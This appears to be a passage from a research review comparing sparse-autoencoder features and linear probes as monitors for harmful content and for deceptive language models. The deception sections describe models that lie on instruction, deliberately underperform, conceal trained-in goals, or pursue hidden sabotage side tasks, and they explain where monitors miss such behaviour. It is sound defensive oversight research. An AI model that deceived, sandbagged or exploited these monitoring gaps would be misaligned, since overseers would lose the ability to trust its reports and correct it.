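One point in favour of sparse features is that the probes benefited from the autoencoder too. Before training any probes, the researchers used the features to find and remove misleading patterns in the data. For instance, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts was a feature for question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions.

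### Moderation at OpenAI

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, reached a more favourable conclusion about sparse features. Working at OpenAI, they used a version of GPT-4o and an autoencoder with about 512,000 features, far larger than most public ones. Their data included 2,610 passages, some of them whole conversations, that experts had labelled for violence, harassment and other restricted content. They also tested how well their methods could recognize wrong answers to factual questions and judge whether film reviews were positive.

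Tillman and Mossing recommend feature-based classifiers over raw-activation probes when a monitor can't use extra computation by the language model. Their recommendation agrees with Anthropic's study, but their comparison has a similar weakness. Their raw-activation probes used either the last token or the maximum of each activation value, and they rejected averaging because it did substantially worse than the last token. Unlike the strongest baseline of Kantamneni and colleagues, none of these methods scores each token before pooling.

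The violence test set is also fairly small, with 222 violent passages and 300 others. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would have a standard error of about 0.01 on it, so the set can reveal only a large advantage.

Their classifiers worked best with about 1,000 features. That makes it harder to explain each flag to a reviewer, because the score may depend on small contributions from hundreds of features.

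Features can also take more computation than a probe. A linear probe on one layer of Gemma 2 2B takes 2,304 multiplications per token, while computing all the features of a 16,384-feature autoencoder takes about 38 million. Some autoencoders keep only the strongest features at each token, so the monitor has to compute every feature to know which to keep. Tillman and Mossing replaced that rule with a fixed threshold, which lets a monitor compute only the features it uses. For 32 features on the Gemma model, that would take about 74,000 multiplications.

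If extra computation is available, they recommend a prompted probe instead. The language model processes the passage again along with a question such as "Does this contain violence?", and a linear probe reads the activation at the end. They found that this method needed fewer labelled examples and generalized well to new kinds of text. It falls between an ordinary probe and an exchange classifier, because the model that wrote the answer processes it again for the monitor.

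The position of the question affects how much text the model has to process. Suppose a monitor checks a 500-token conversation for ten kinds of harm, with a 20-token question for each. If part of each question comes before the conversation, the model has to process the conversation ten times, for a total of 5,200 tokens including the questions. If all the questions come afterwards, it can process the conversation once and add each question separately, for a total of 700 tokens.

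### Summing features to detect toxicity

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared ways of pooling features for detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in five languages. They used public autoencoders for three Gemma 2 models. One method kept only the 20 or 50 strongest features at each token. Another summed each feature's values over the whole text, then set the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise.

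The second method did about as well as the best version of the first, without selecting the strongest features. Both often beat a linear probe on the last token. The researchers conclude that features outperform raw activations, but their probe used only the last token, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement comes from the features and how much from pooling across tokens.

Adding up strengths also makes the result depend on length. Suppose a feature fires once every 100 tokens with a strength of 0.5. In a 100-token text, its total is 0.5, which becomes 0. In a 1,000-token text, its total is 5, which becomes 1. A long harmless answer would therefore switch on many features that a short one would not. Dividing each total by the number of tokens would remove this effect but also weaken the signal from a short harmful passage in a long text.

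Toxicity classifiers did best when trained and tested in the same language, with an F1 above 0.99 in English. Classifiers trained on English and applied to other languages did moderately worse, so the features only partly transferred across languages.

Goodfire, a company with a commercial interest in interpretability tools, makes a broader objection to the negative results. In its work on detecting personal data for the Japanese company Rakuten, it argues that earlier tests may have underestimated how well features work in real use, because those tests used clear tasks, good labels and data that differed little from the training set. This is a fair criticism of many benchmarks. But features also did not outperform ordinary probes when Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately corrupted their labels, or when both they and Smith and colleagues tested on data that differed from the training set.

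### A streaming detector without token labels

Fang and colleagues, who introduced the detector NExT-Guard in March 2026, argue that a guard model trained to judge complete responses already represents harm at individual tokens, and that sparse features can expose this information without token labels.

They start with complete exchanges labelled safe or unsafe and record each feature's highest strength in each exchange. They then give feature j a score:

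s(j) = (unsafe mean − safe mean) / (unsafe standard deviation + safe standard deviation)

Suppose one feature averages 4 on unsafe exchanges and 1 on safe ones, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. Its score is (4 − 1)/(2 + 1) = 1. Another feature averages 10 on unsafe exchanges and 0.5 on safe ones, with standard deviations of 18 and 1, so its score is (10 − 0.5)/(18 + 1) = 0.5. The second feature has a much larger difference in means but a lower score, because its activation varies widely across unsafe exchanges.

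At each token of a new response, NExT-Guard multiplies the strength of each selected feature by its score and adds up the results. If the two features have strengths of 3 and 2, the total is 1 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. NExT-Guard stops the response once the total exceeds a threshold. Fang and colleagues call the method training-free, but it still needs labelled exchanges to choose the features and set their scores.

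The table gives the F1 for unsafe responses, in percent:

| Detector | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | AEGIS 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-Guard | 88.8 | 81.2 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, streaming | 63.7 | 84.6 | 82.7 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, complete responses | 63.2 | 84.8 | 85.1 | 77.7 |

NExT-Guard's lead comes entirely from SafeRLHF. On the other two datasets, it averages 82.1, compared with 83.7 for the streaming Qwen3Guard and 85.0 for the version that reads complete responses, whose activations NExT-Guard uses.

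The SafeRLHF result may depend on how that dataset defines harm. If half of its responses are unsafe, a detector that flagged every response would have an F1 of 67%, which is higher than any of the existing guards achieved. The guards probably applied a different definition of harm from the one used to label the dataset. Fang and colleagues chose NExT-Guard's features using the training portions of existing safety datasets, which could have helped it match the benchmarks' labels.

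The experiment also lacks the most informative baseline, a linear probe trained on the same activations and labels. Without it, we can't tell whether the autoencoder helped. Jiao and colleagues also beat a guard model by training a new classifier on its activations, but they didn't use an autoencoder. A probe trained with Cunningham and colleagues' softmax-weighted loss doesn't need token labels either.

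Fang and colleagues also tried an ordinary Qwen3 8B model instead of the guard. Features from its middle or late layers gave an F1 between 80 and 85 on all three datasets, so the detector didn't need a model with safety fine-tuning. Features from an early layer did much worse.

For violence, they tested individual features as detectors on AEGIS 2.0. Features with higher scores tended to have higher precision and a higher true-positive rate, so the scoring formula finds useful features for violent content. But they show this only in a scatter plot and don't report an F1 for violence, so we can't compare the whole detector with other guards on that category.

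It is also unclear whether NExT-Guard needs a newly trained autoencoder. Fang and colleagues say that it can use public autoencoders made for the guard's base model, but they report training one on the guard itself for their experiments. Reusing a public one would make the method much easier to adopt.

### How well the labels describe the features

An operator might choose sparse features even if they detect harm slightly less accurately than ordinary probes, because the feature labels could explain each flag. How useful those explanations are depends on how well the labels describe what the features respond to.

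In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) produced explanations for 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror in a small language model, Qwen2.5 3B. To find candidates, they took prompts about a harmful concept and had a language model rewrite each one without the concept, changing as little else as possible. They kept features that fired on enough of the original prompts and rarely on the rewritten ones. This controls for topic and style better than comparing unrelated harmful and harmless texts.

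A second language model then wrote an explanation for each feature, based on texts where the feature fired. To test each explanation, the researchers had a model use it to predict where the feature would fire, and measured how well the predictions correlated with the feature's actual strengths. With the best explainer, DeepSeek-R1, the correlation averaged 0.33. At that level, an explanation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the feature's strength. An explanation such as "violent threat" next to a flagged sentence therefore gives a reviewer a clue to what triggered the feature, but not a reliable reason for the flag.

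The project also shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful safety features. These are the results for autoencoders trained on the MLP outputs of one layer:

| Active features per token | Reconstruction error | Safety features found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The last autoencoder reconstructed the activations almost perfectly but had no features that met the researchers' criteria for a safety concept. With 200 active features, an autoencoder on the residual stream had 505 safety features, fewer than half as many as the one on the MLP outputs.

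Even a well-chosen set of features can miss obvious cases. When Weng and colleagues asked the model about 20 pornographic websites, three features generally tracked whether it recognized them as adult sites. The exception was OnlyFans. The model confidently described it as an adult site, but all three features barely activated, so a monitor built on them would have missed it.

In another example, an English request about child sexual abuse activated a series of increasingly abstract features, ending with features for concepts such as sexual exploitation, and the model refused. A Hindi request activated these features weakly or not at all, and the model did not refuse. The researchers think the model failed to understand the concepts in Hindi. If so, an ordinary probe would probably have had trouble detecting the harm too.

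Weng and colleagues compared autoencoders with one another rather than with probes, and their case studies concern sexual content rather than violence. They catalogued features that others could use in a detector, but they don't show that such a detector would be accurate.

### Persistent features as detectors

Features that stay active across a passage might seem to avoid the need for pooling. In one important case, though, they give exactly the same result as smoothing the scores of ordinary features. Suppose every feature in a persistent autoencoder has the same λ, and a detector multiplies each feature's running state by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Call that sum H(t), and let A(t) be the same weighted sum of the current activations. Each state is an exponential average with the same λ, so the sum is one too:

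H(t) = λ·H(t−1) + (1 − λ)·A(t)

Persistence by itself therefore adds nothing that a monitor couldn't get by smoothing one number, as Cunningham and colleagues do with their probe's scores.

Any advantage of sparse features over ordinary probes has to come from training the features differently or from smoothing them over different numbers of tokens. For example, a detector could average a violence feature over about 20 tokens while counting a password feature immediately. A single smoothed probe has to use the same window for both. But an operator could train two probes, one with heavy smoothing and one with none, using almost no extra compute.

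Luo and colleagues tested persistent, or "slow", features as detectors in their prompt-injection experiment. Long after the injected text, slow features kept more of the signal than ordinary features did. But each classifier used a single token, so the experiment didn't test ordinary features with pooling across tokens, which made a large difference for Kantamneni and colleagues.

A fair test for harmful outputs would use the same activations and labelled responses for every detector, and give ordinary features and probes their best pooling rules. It would also report results for violent stories and short leaks separately, because persistence should help detect the stories but may make the leaks harder to detect.

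Better autoencoder designs have so far made little difference to classification. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from October 2023 to December 2024, including the Matryoshka autoencoder that Bhalla and colleagues later built their temporal version on. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Known harms and unknown ones

All these comparisons start with a known harm and labelled examples of it. That favours a probe, because it is trained directly to tell those examples apart. An autoencoder learns its features before anyone specifies the harm, so it could be more useful for finding problems that nobody has thought to label.

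Bricken and colleagues found such a problem in their own training data. One feature that their classifier treated as strong evidence of harmlessness fired on instructions for formatting academic papers. In the synthetic data, these instructions mostly appeared in harmless prompts. The feature also helped the researchers find a weakness in the ordinary probe. When they added requests for an abstract, keywords or a 2,000-word answer to 300 harmful prompts, both the probe and the feature-based classifier now rated almost all of them as harmless.

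They also looked for a weakness without the autoencoder, by examining texts that activated the probe's most heavily weighted activation values. Based on these texts, they added phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which had little effect. Kantamneni and colleagues used a better method to inspect a probe: they applied it to 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and looked at where it scored highest. The probe was meant to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's, but it scored punctuation highest, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop. The researchers first found this flaw through a sparse feature, but they could have found it with the probe alone.

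Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objects to judging autoencoders by whether a classifier on a few features generalizes better than an ordinary probe. In a discussion of the Google DeepMind results, he argues that even a perfect set of features might not pass that test. He sees more promise in letting people remove features they know are misleading. If all the violent texts in a training set are fiction, for example, a probe may learn to detect fiction instead of violence. The usual remedy is to collect violent news reports and harmless stories. With labelled features, a person could delete the ones for fiction without collecting more data.

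Marks and colleagues used this method to remove gender from a classifier that predicts people's professions. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would come up often, since people could put the same effort into collecting better data.

The discoveries by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and Kantamneni and colleagues all concern flaws in datasets. Finding a new kind of harm in a model's outputs is harder, because there may be no set of harmless outputs to compare them with. Once someone has found a new kind of harm, they can label examples and train an ordinary probe to detect it.

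## Whether deception leaves a signal that lasts through an answer

Deception is much harder to label than violence. A battle scene is plainly violent, but an answer can mislead without saying anything false, by leaving out an important fact or stressing unimportant ones. A crime novel or a lesson on fraud can contain many lies without deceiving its reader. As in the museum example, the same sentence can also be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another.

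### Four things a detector might pick up

A detector trained on examples of deception might learn to respond to false statements, to the model's knowledge that a statement is false, to an intention to mislead, or to lying as a topic. Suppose a hotel's pool will be closed throughout May:

| Output | False statement | Known to be false | Meant to mislead | About lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The pool is open in May", from an assistant with last year's calendar | Yes | No | No | No |
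| The same words, from an assistant that has the right calendar and is trying to win a booking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Guests love our pool", from that second assistant | No | No | Yes | No |
| A villain's lie in a story the user asked for | Yes | Yes | No | Often |
| An article on how con artists work | No | No | No | Yes |

Researchers disagree about which of these to target. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) targets knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. This excludes statements that are misleading but true, so the detector isn't meant to catch "Guests love our pool". *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A detector for strategic deception should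 not flag the villain.

### Two accounts of one answer

Suppose a guest tells the hotel's assistant that she wants to swim every day and asks whether the hotel is a good choice for a week in May. The assistant's instructions mention the pool closure but also tell it to win bookings by any means. It writes a misleading answer of five sentences. The model may represent that it is misleading the guest throughout the answer, or it may compute this only where it affects the next word.

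| Sentence | Signal if the state lasts | Signal if the decision is local |
|---|---|---|
| "Thanks for thinking of us!" | Raised | None |
| "We're five minutes from the beach." | Raised | None |
| "Guests often say the pool is their favourite part." | Raised | Perhaps at the end, where a warning would belong |
| "It will be open every day of your stay." | Raised | High around "open" |
| "Breakfast runs until ten." | Raised | None |

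Omission is hard to explain on the local account. The third sentence misleads the guest because of what doesn't follow it, so there is no false word where a monitor could look for a signal. If the state lasts through the answer, a monitor could detect the omission from any of the five sentences, and a feature trained to persist would be a natural way to represent that state.

The accounts also predict different results for pooling. Suppose the answer has 60 tokens, and a probe's scores on honest text are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A lasting state might raise every score by 0.5, while a local decision might raise three scores by 4. These are the shares of such answers that each rule would catch at a 1% false-positive rate:

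| Pooling | Lasting state | Local decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 94% | 22% |
| Maximum | 6% | 96% |

Real scores are correlated, so the contrast would be less extreme. But averaging should still clearly outperform taking the maximum if deception is a lasting state, and the reverse should hold if it is a few isolated decisions.

### Apollo Research's probe

Most recent work builds on a linear probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, described in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain how to train one. The researchers take a simple factual statement and present it as the model's own response twice, once after a prompt to act as an honest person and once after a prompt to act as a deceptive one. They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe's input covers "The blue whale is the"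 but not the next word, "largest" or "smallest". They train the probe to tell which of the two prompts preceded the statement.

This training targets a lasting state, because it leaves out the part of the sentence that would be true or false. Apollo's method scores a new response by averaging the probe's scores over every token in the response except any written reasoning. It sets the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary answers from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses.

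The probe worked well on quite different tasks, including one in which a model conceals insider trading and one in which it deliberately does badly on a test. Natarajan and colleagues report that its AUROC was above 0.96 on such datasets. Apollo also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate, but *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports only 73.2% after correcting an apparent mistake in the published code.

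The code had set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole answers. Suppose 98 ordinary answers have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two short answers have five tokens each, all scoring 3. A threshold just above 0 flags only 0.1% of the tokens but 2% of the answers, twice the intended rate. A monitor that averages scores over an answer needs a threshold set from those averages.

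The probe also flagged some completely honest responses. Natarajan and colleagues cite follow-up work in which similar probes often flagged fiction and role-play, which suggests that the probes partly detect whether writing is factual or creative.

### The lie or the instruction to lie

A probe that can tell the two prompts apart on the words "The blue whale is the" must be using a signal that lasts beyond the prompt. That signal might be an intention to deceive or a trace of the instruction.

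In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) told Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and trained probes on the last token of each response. The AUROC was at least 0.998 for every model size. But in 29% to 41% of the cases where the model was told to answer falsely, it gave the correct answer anyway. The probes scored these answers as highly as actual lies. On the largest model, the AUROC was 1.000 for the lies and 0.998 for the correct answers.

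Kumar points out that the probe could be detecting either an intention to deceive or the kind of prompt. In either case, it isn't detecting a false statement, so a probe like this might still flag the answer if the hotel's assistant ignored its instructions and told the guest about the closure.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a cleaner control. The researchers inserted text that makes no claim about the fact in question, so it can't be a lie, and averaged the activations over that text. Probes on these averages still separated honest from deceptive instructions. A high AUROC on that task is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects lies.

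Kumar found little support for the simpler explanation that lying makes a model less certain of its next word and that probes detect this uncertainty. Removing the part of the probe's score that uncertainty could predict lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) measured uncertainty in the output itself, using both averages and extremes over each response. Instructions to say false things raised uncertainty in some models and lowered it in others, so a monitor can't rely on it as a general sign of lying.

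Natarajan and colleagues offer indirect evidence on where in a response the signal lies. They trained 2,000 probes, varying the prompts, facts, layers and tokens used. The token choices included the first five, the first ten and nearly all of them. The choice of prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of tokens explained only 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 0.3%.

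The result favours a lasting state, because the first five tokens should usually have done much worse if the signal appeared only where the model states something false. But the share for each factor depends on how widely the researchers varied it, so the result isn't decisive. They generated dozens of prompt pairs, some unrelated to deception, and those would make the effect of token choice look small by comparison. They also varied only which tokens to use, and didn't compare the average with the maximum.

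### Poor transfer between kinds of lie

If models represented all deception the same way, a probe trained on one kind of lie should detect others. Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, tests this with lies that differ in why the model lies and what it lies about. Existing detectors often failed on it, especially on lies that can't be identified from the transcript alone.

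Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, repeated part of the test on Mistral Small 3.1, an open model with 24 billion parameters. Their ordinary probe learned from individual response tokens and scored new responses by their average activation. They also tried a probe that reads the activation after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No". The table gives AUROC for probes about two-thirds of the way through the model:

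| Kind of lie | Ordinary probe | Follow-up probe | Follow-up probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, on instruction | 0.84 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The last column shows that, in each dataset, the activations contained information that separates lies from honest answers. The probes in the other columns didn't detect it because they were trained on different lies. Changing where the probes read the activations didn't solve the problem.

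An AUROC of 0.13 is much worse than guessing, since it means the probe ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies 87% of the time. Moustafa and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents denying hazardous knowledge in the opposite way from direct fabrication. But these lies resemble refusals, while the honest answers admit to dangerous knowledge, so the probe may have learned to treat a cautious tone as honest. Reversing the probe's scores would give an AUROC of 0.87 here but ruin its detection of false identities.

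Kumar found the same pattern on the largest Gemma model. A probe trained on instructed falsehoods had an AUROC of 1.00 on new examples of the same kind, but 0.46 on deceptive role-play and 0.147 on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their beliefs. Probes trained on plain text also fell to chance when the model answered in unusual styles, such as pirate speech, but adding four styles to the training data restored the average AUROC to 0.983 on four other styles. Varied training can stop a probe from relying on style, but these tests still used instructions to lie, so they don't show whether the probe detects the lie itself.

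A probe can also do better if its training prompt matches the kind of lie. Across ten datasets, Natarajan and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.689 with the standard prompts and 0.721 with the best single replacement. Choosing the best prompt separately for each dataset gave 0.797, although the researchers picked these prompts using the test results, which makes them look better than they are. They advise organizations to decide which kind of deception worries them most and train a probe for it.

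Omission is a partial exception to the idea that a probe best detects the kind of deception it was trained on. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, exaggerations or omissions, and the omission probes did best on both hazardous-knowledge datasets in the deeper layer. Probes trained on a mixture of all three never did best. The test responses contained wrong answers or false denials. The omission probes' success makes sense for the denials, which withhold information. But both kinds of response contain false statements, so the experiment doesn't show that a probe can detect an answer that misleads using only true statements.

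### Sparse features for deception

Moustafa and colleagues also compared raw activations with about 131,000 sparse features from the same layer of Gemma 2 27B. Averaged over the four kinds of lie, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.50 on raw activations and 0.48 on sparse features. Both scores are at chance, so they are little guide to how sparse features would perform in a working detector. The follow-up probes trained on the same kind of lie are more informative because they do work, and their AUROC averaged 0.77 with either input.

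These were ordinary features that weren't trained to persist. But persistence alone wouldn't fix the transfer problem, because a feature that stays active throughout instructed lies could still be inactive when a model denies having dangerous knowledge, just as a probe can be.

### Why intention is hard to label

All these results depend on labels marking when a model was deceiving someone. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers often can't know this, for three reasons.

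Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. A stick insect deceives predators without planning anything, while a poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice could be more like the insect. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model knows about its audience and see whether its behaviour adapts.

Role-play causes another ambiguity. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When the researchers asked it who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A model that regards the scene as fiction may not intend to deceive anyone, so a detector that doesn't flag the answer could be right even though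 the answer is labeled a lie.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen. They think the prompt may have changed the model's belief about its identity, which would make its answer sincere.

Targeting known falsehoods avoids some of this, because researchers don't have to establish the model's motive, only that it believes its statement is false. One way to do that is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. But labels made this way count deception as honest whenever the chain of thought doesn't reveal it, and a probe would be most useful in those cases.

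Deception may also have no common signal. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays a particular kind of attack, although it has no internal representation of that attack and finds each move through a separate search. A model could likewise deceive people in many situations through many unrelated mechanisms. That would explain the inverted scores in the transfer tests, though narrow training data could also produce them.

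### Asking the model after each step

Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, avoid both averages and maxima by applying the probe to text they add after the model's answer or action. They insert a question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and supply the reply themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The difference between the probe's scores for the two replies indicates which one looks like a lie.

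The researchers trained their probes on 152,980 transcripts in which the text itself shows whether the final reply is false. Some of the probes combine many tokens and layers. They then tested the probes on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other tools. Some agents had instructions to pursue a hidden side task alongside the user's task, and the probe had to recognize each step from the point where the agent began the side task.

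The agent has its secret instructions before it acts on them, so a lasting intention to deceive could raise the score from the first step. In the episode that Hollinsworth and colleagues plot, the score crosses the threshold when the agent begins the side task. That fits the question they asked after every step, "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", since "No" is true until then and false afterwards. The score can stay high later because the model can look back at what it did each time they ask, so a high score isn't evidence that the agent continuously represents itself as deceptive. The lower score before the side task isn't evidence against a lasting intention either, because the question is about what the agent did.

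The best probes slightly outperformed monitors that read only the text. Their AUROC was 98.7% on SHADE-Arena, a set of such sabotage tasks, against 97.7% for the best text monitor, and 98.0% against 97.6% on a second set, BashArena. The gap was much larger at a 1% false-positive rate, where one probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model.

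However, the monitors were at a disadvantage because they couldn't see the agent's system prompt or its reasoning, while the agent's activations can reflect all its instructions, including those for the side task. A model that developed a hidden goal in training would have no such instructions.

Questions could also help detect omissions. Smith and colleagues suggest questioning a model and running a falsehood detector on its replies. If someone asked the hotel's assistant whether it had left out anything a swimmer should know, "No" would be a plain lie. This works only if the operator thinks to ask the right question.

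### Lies that training puts into a model

Researchers remove the instructions from the text by training model organisms, models with a deliberately added flaw. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 that hide something, such as a habit of inventing citations, and deny it when asked. To check that the denials were lies, they kept only responses in which the model's reasoning gave a clear sign that it knew about the behaviour.

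The Apollo probe did much worse on these models than on instructed lies. Its median AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, and its balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of lies and honest answers it classifies correctly) fell from 0.85 to 0.52, close to chance. The probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, so part of the problem was its threshold, which was set on ordinary answers and no longer suited these models. A probe trained on the question "Did you lie?" had a higher balanced accuracy of 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the chain of thought to select the examples.

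Hollinsworth and colleagues used more training data and larger probes, and got better results on seven of these organisms and one of their own. The probes' AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight. In the clearest case, two models gave the same denial, which was a lie from one and true from the other. With the reasoning removed, the probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 99.5%, which no monitor could do from the text. But simply comparing the model's probabilities of answering "Yes" and "No" to the follow-up question worked about as well across the eight organisms, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against 90.8% for the probe.

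The researchers built their own model organism, which steers customers toward a fictional cloud company, but only when the system prompt says the user is a business. When business users asked about this goal, the model denied it, and the probe classified these denials as lies almost perfectly. When free users asked, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials, at a 2% false-positive rate. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't believe it has the goal when talking to free users. If they are right, even knowledge built into a model's weights doesn't produce a constant signal, and a monitor can detect it only in conversations that activate it.

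A related problem is distinguishing a model that hides an answer from one that doesn't know it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.718 on this task using activations, compared with 0.645 using a combination of behavioural tests and 0.517 using the text alone. Activations clearly help, but a detector with an AUROC of 0.718 would make many mistakes.

A probe with a very high AUROC can still miss most deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects when agents falsify information, but the probe caught only 18.9% of deceptive runs at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns. Including concealment and evasive answers along with falsification lowered the AUROC to 0.943. The deceptive agent was a Gemini model, but the probe used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed the same transcripts. The probe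 therefore couldn't detect any information in Gemini's activations that didn't appear in the text.

### Averaging or the maximum

The evidence suggests that deception leaves a lasting signal when a prompt tells the model to deceive. Probes trained on words that precede any falsehood can detect later deception, the choice of tokens seems to matter little, and the signal appears even in text that makes no relevant claim. Averaging probe scores across tokens suits a signal this widespread. But much of the signal may come from the instruction to deceive, which an operator could often find by reading the prompt.

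False statements look much more local. In the earlier comparison on long factual answers, max pooling beat mean pooling on all three models. Those were errors rather than deliberate lies, but a lie can be just as brief. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025), a study of statements written by people, cites an experiment in which writers marked the deceptive parts of their own accounts. They marked 37.06% of the content in deceptive accounts and 29.21% in truthful ones. If a detector recognized every deceptive passage and averaged its scores over each account, the average scores for the two kinds would differ by only about eight points.

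A more direct test would compare token-by-token scores for an honest and a deceptive answer that use the same words. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) plots scores for one such pair. Only the persona in the system prompt differs, so any difference in the scores comes from context. Repeating this over many pairs, and including correct answers from models told to lie, would show whether the signal stays raised throughout an answer or peaks at the false words. Until then, an operator worried about a single lie in a long, otherwise honest answer has better reason to use a short window or ask a follow-up question than to average over the whole answer.
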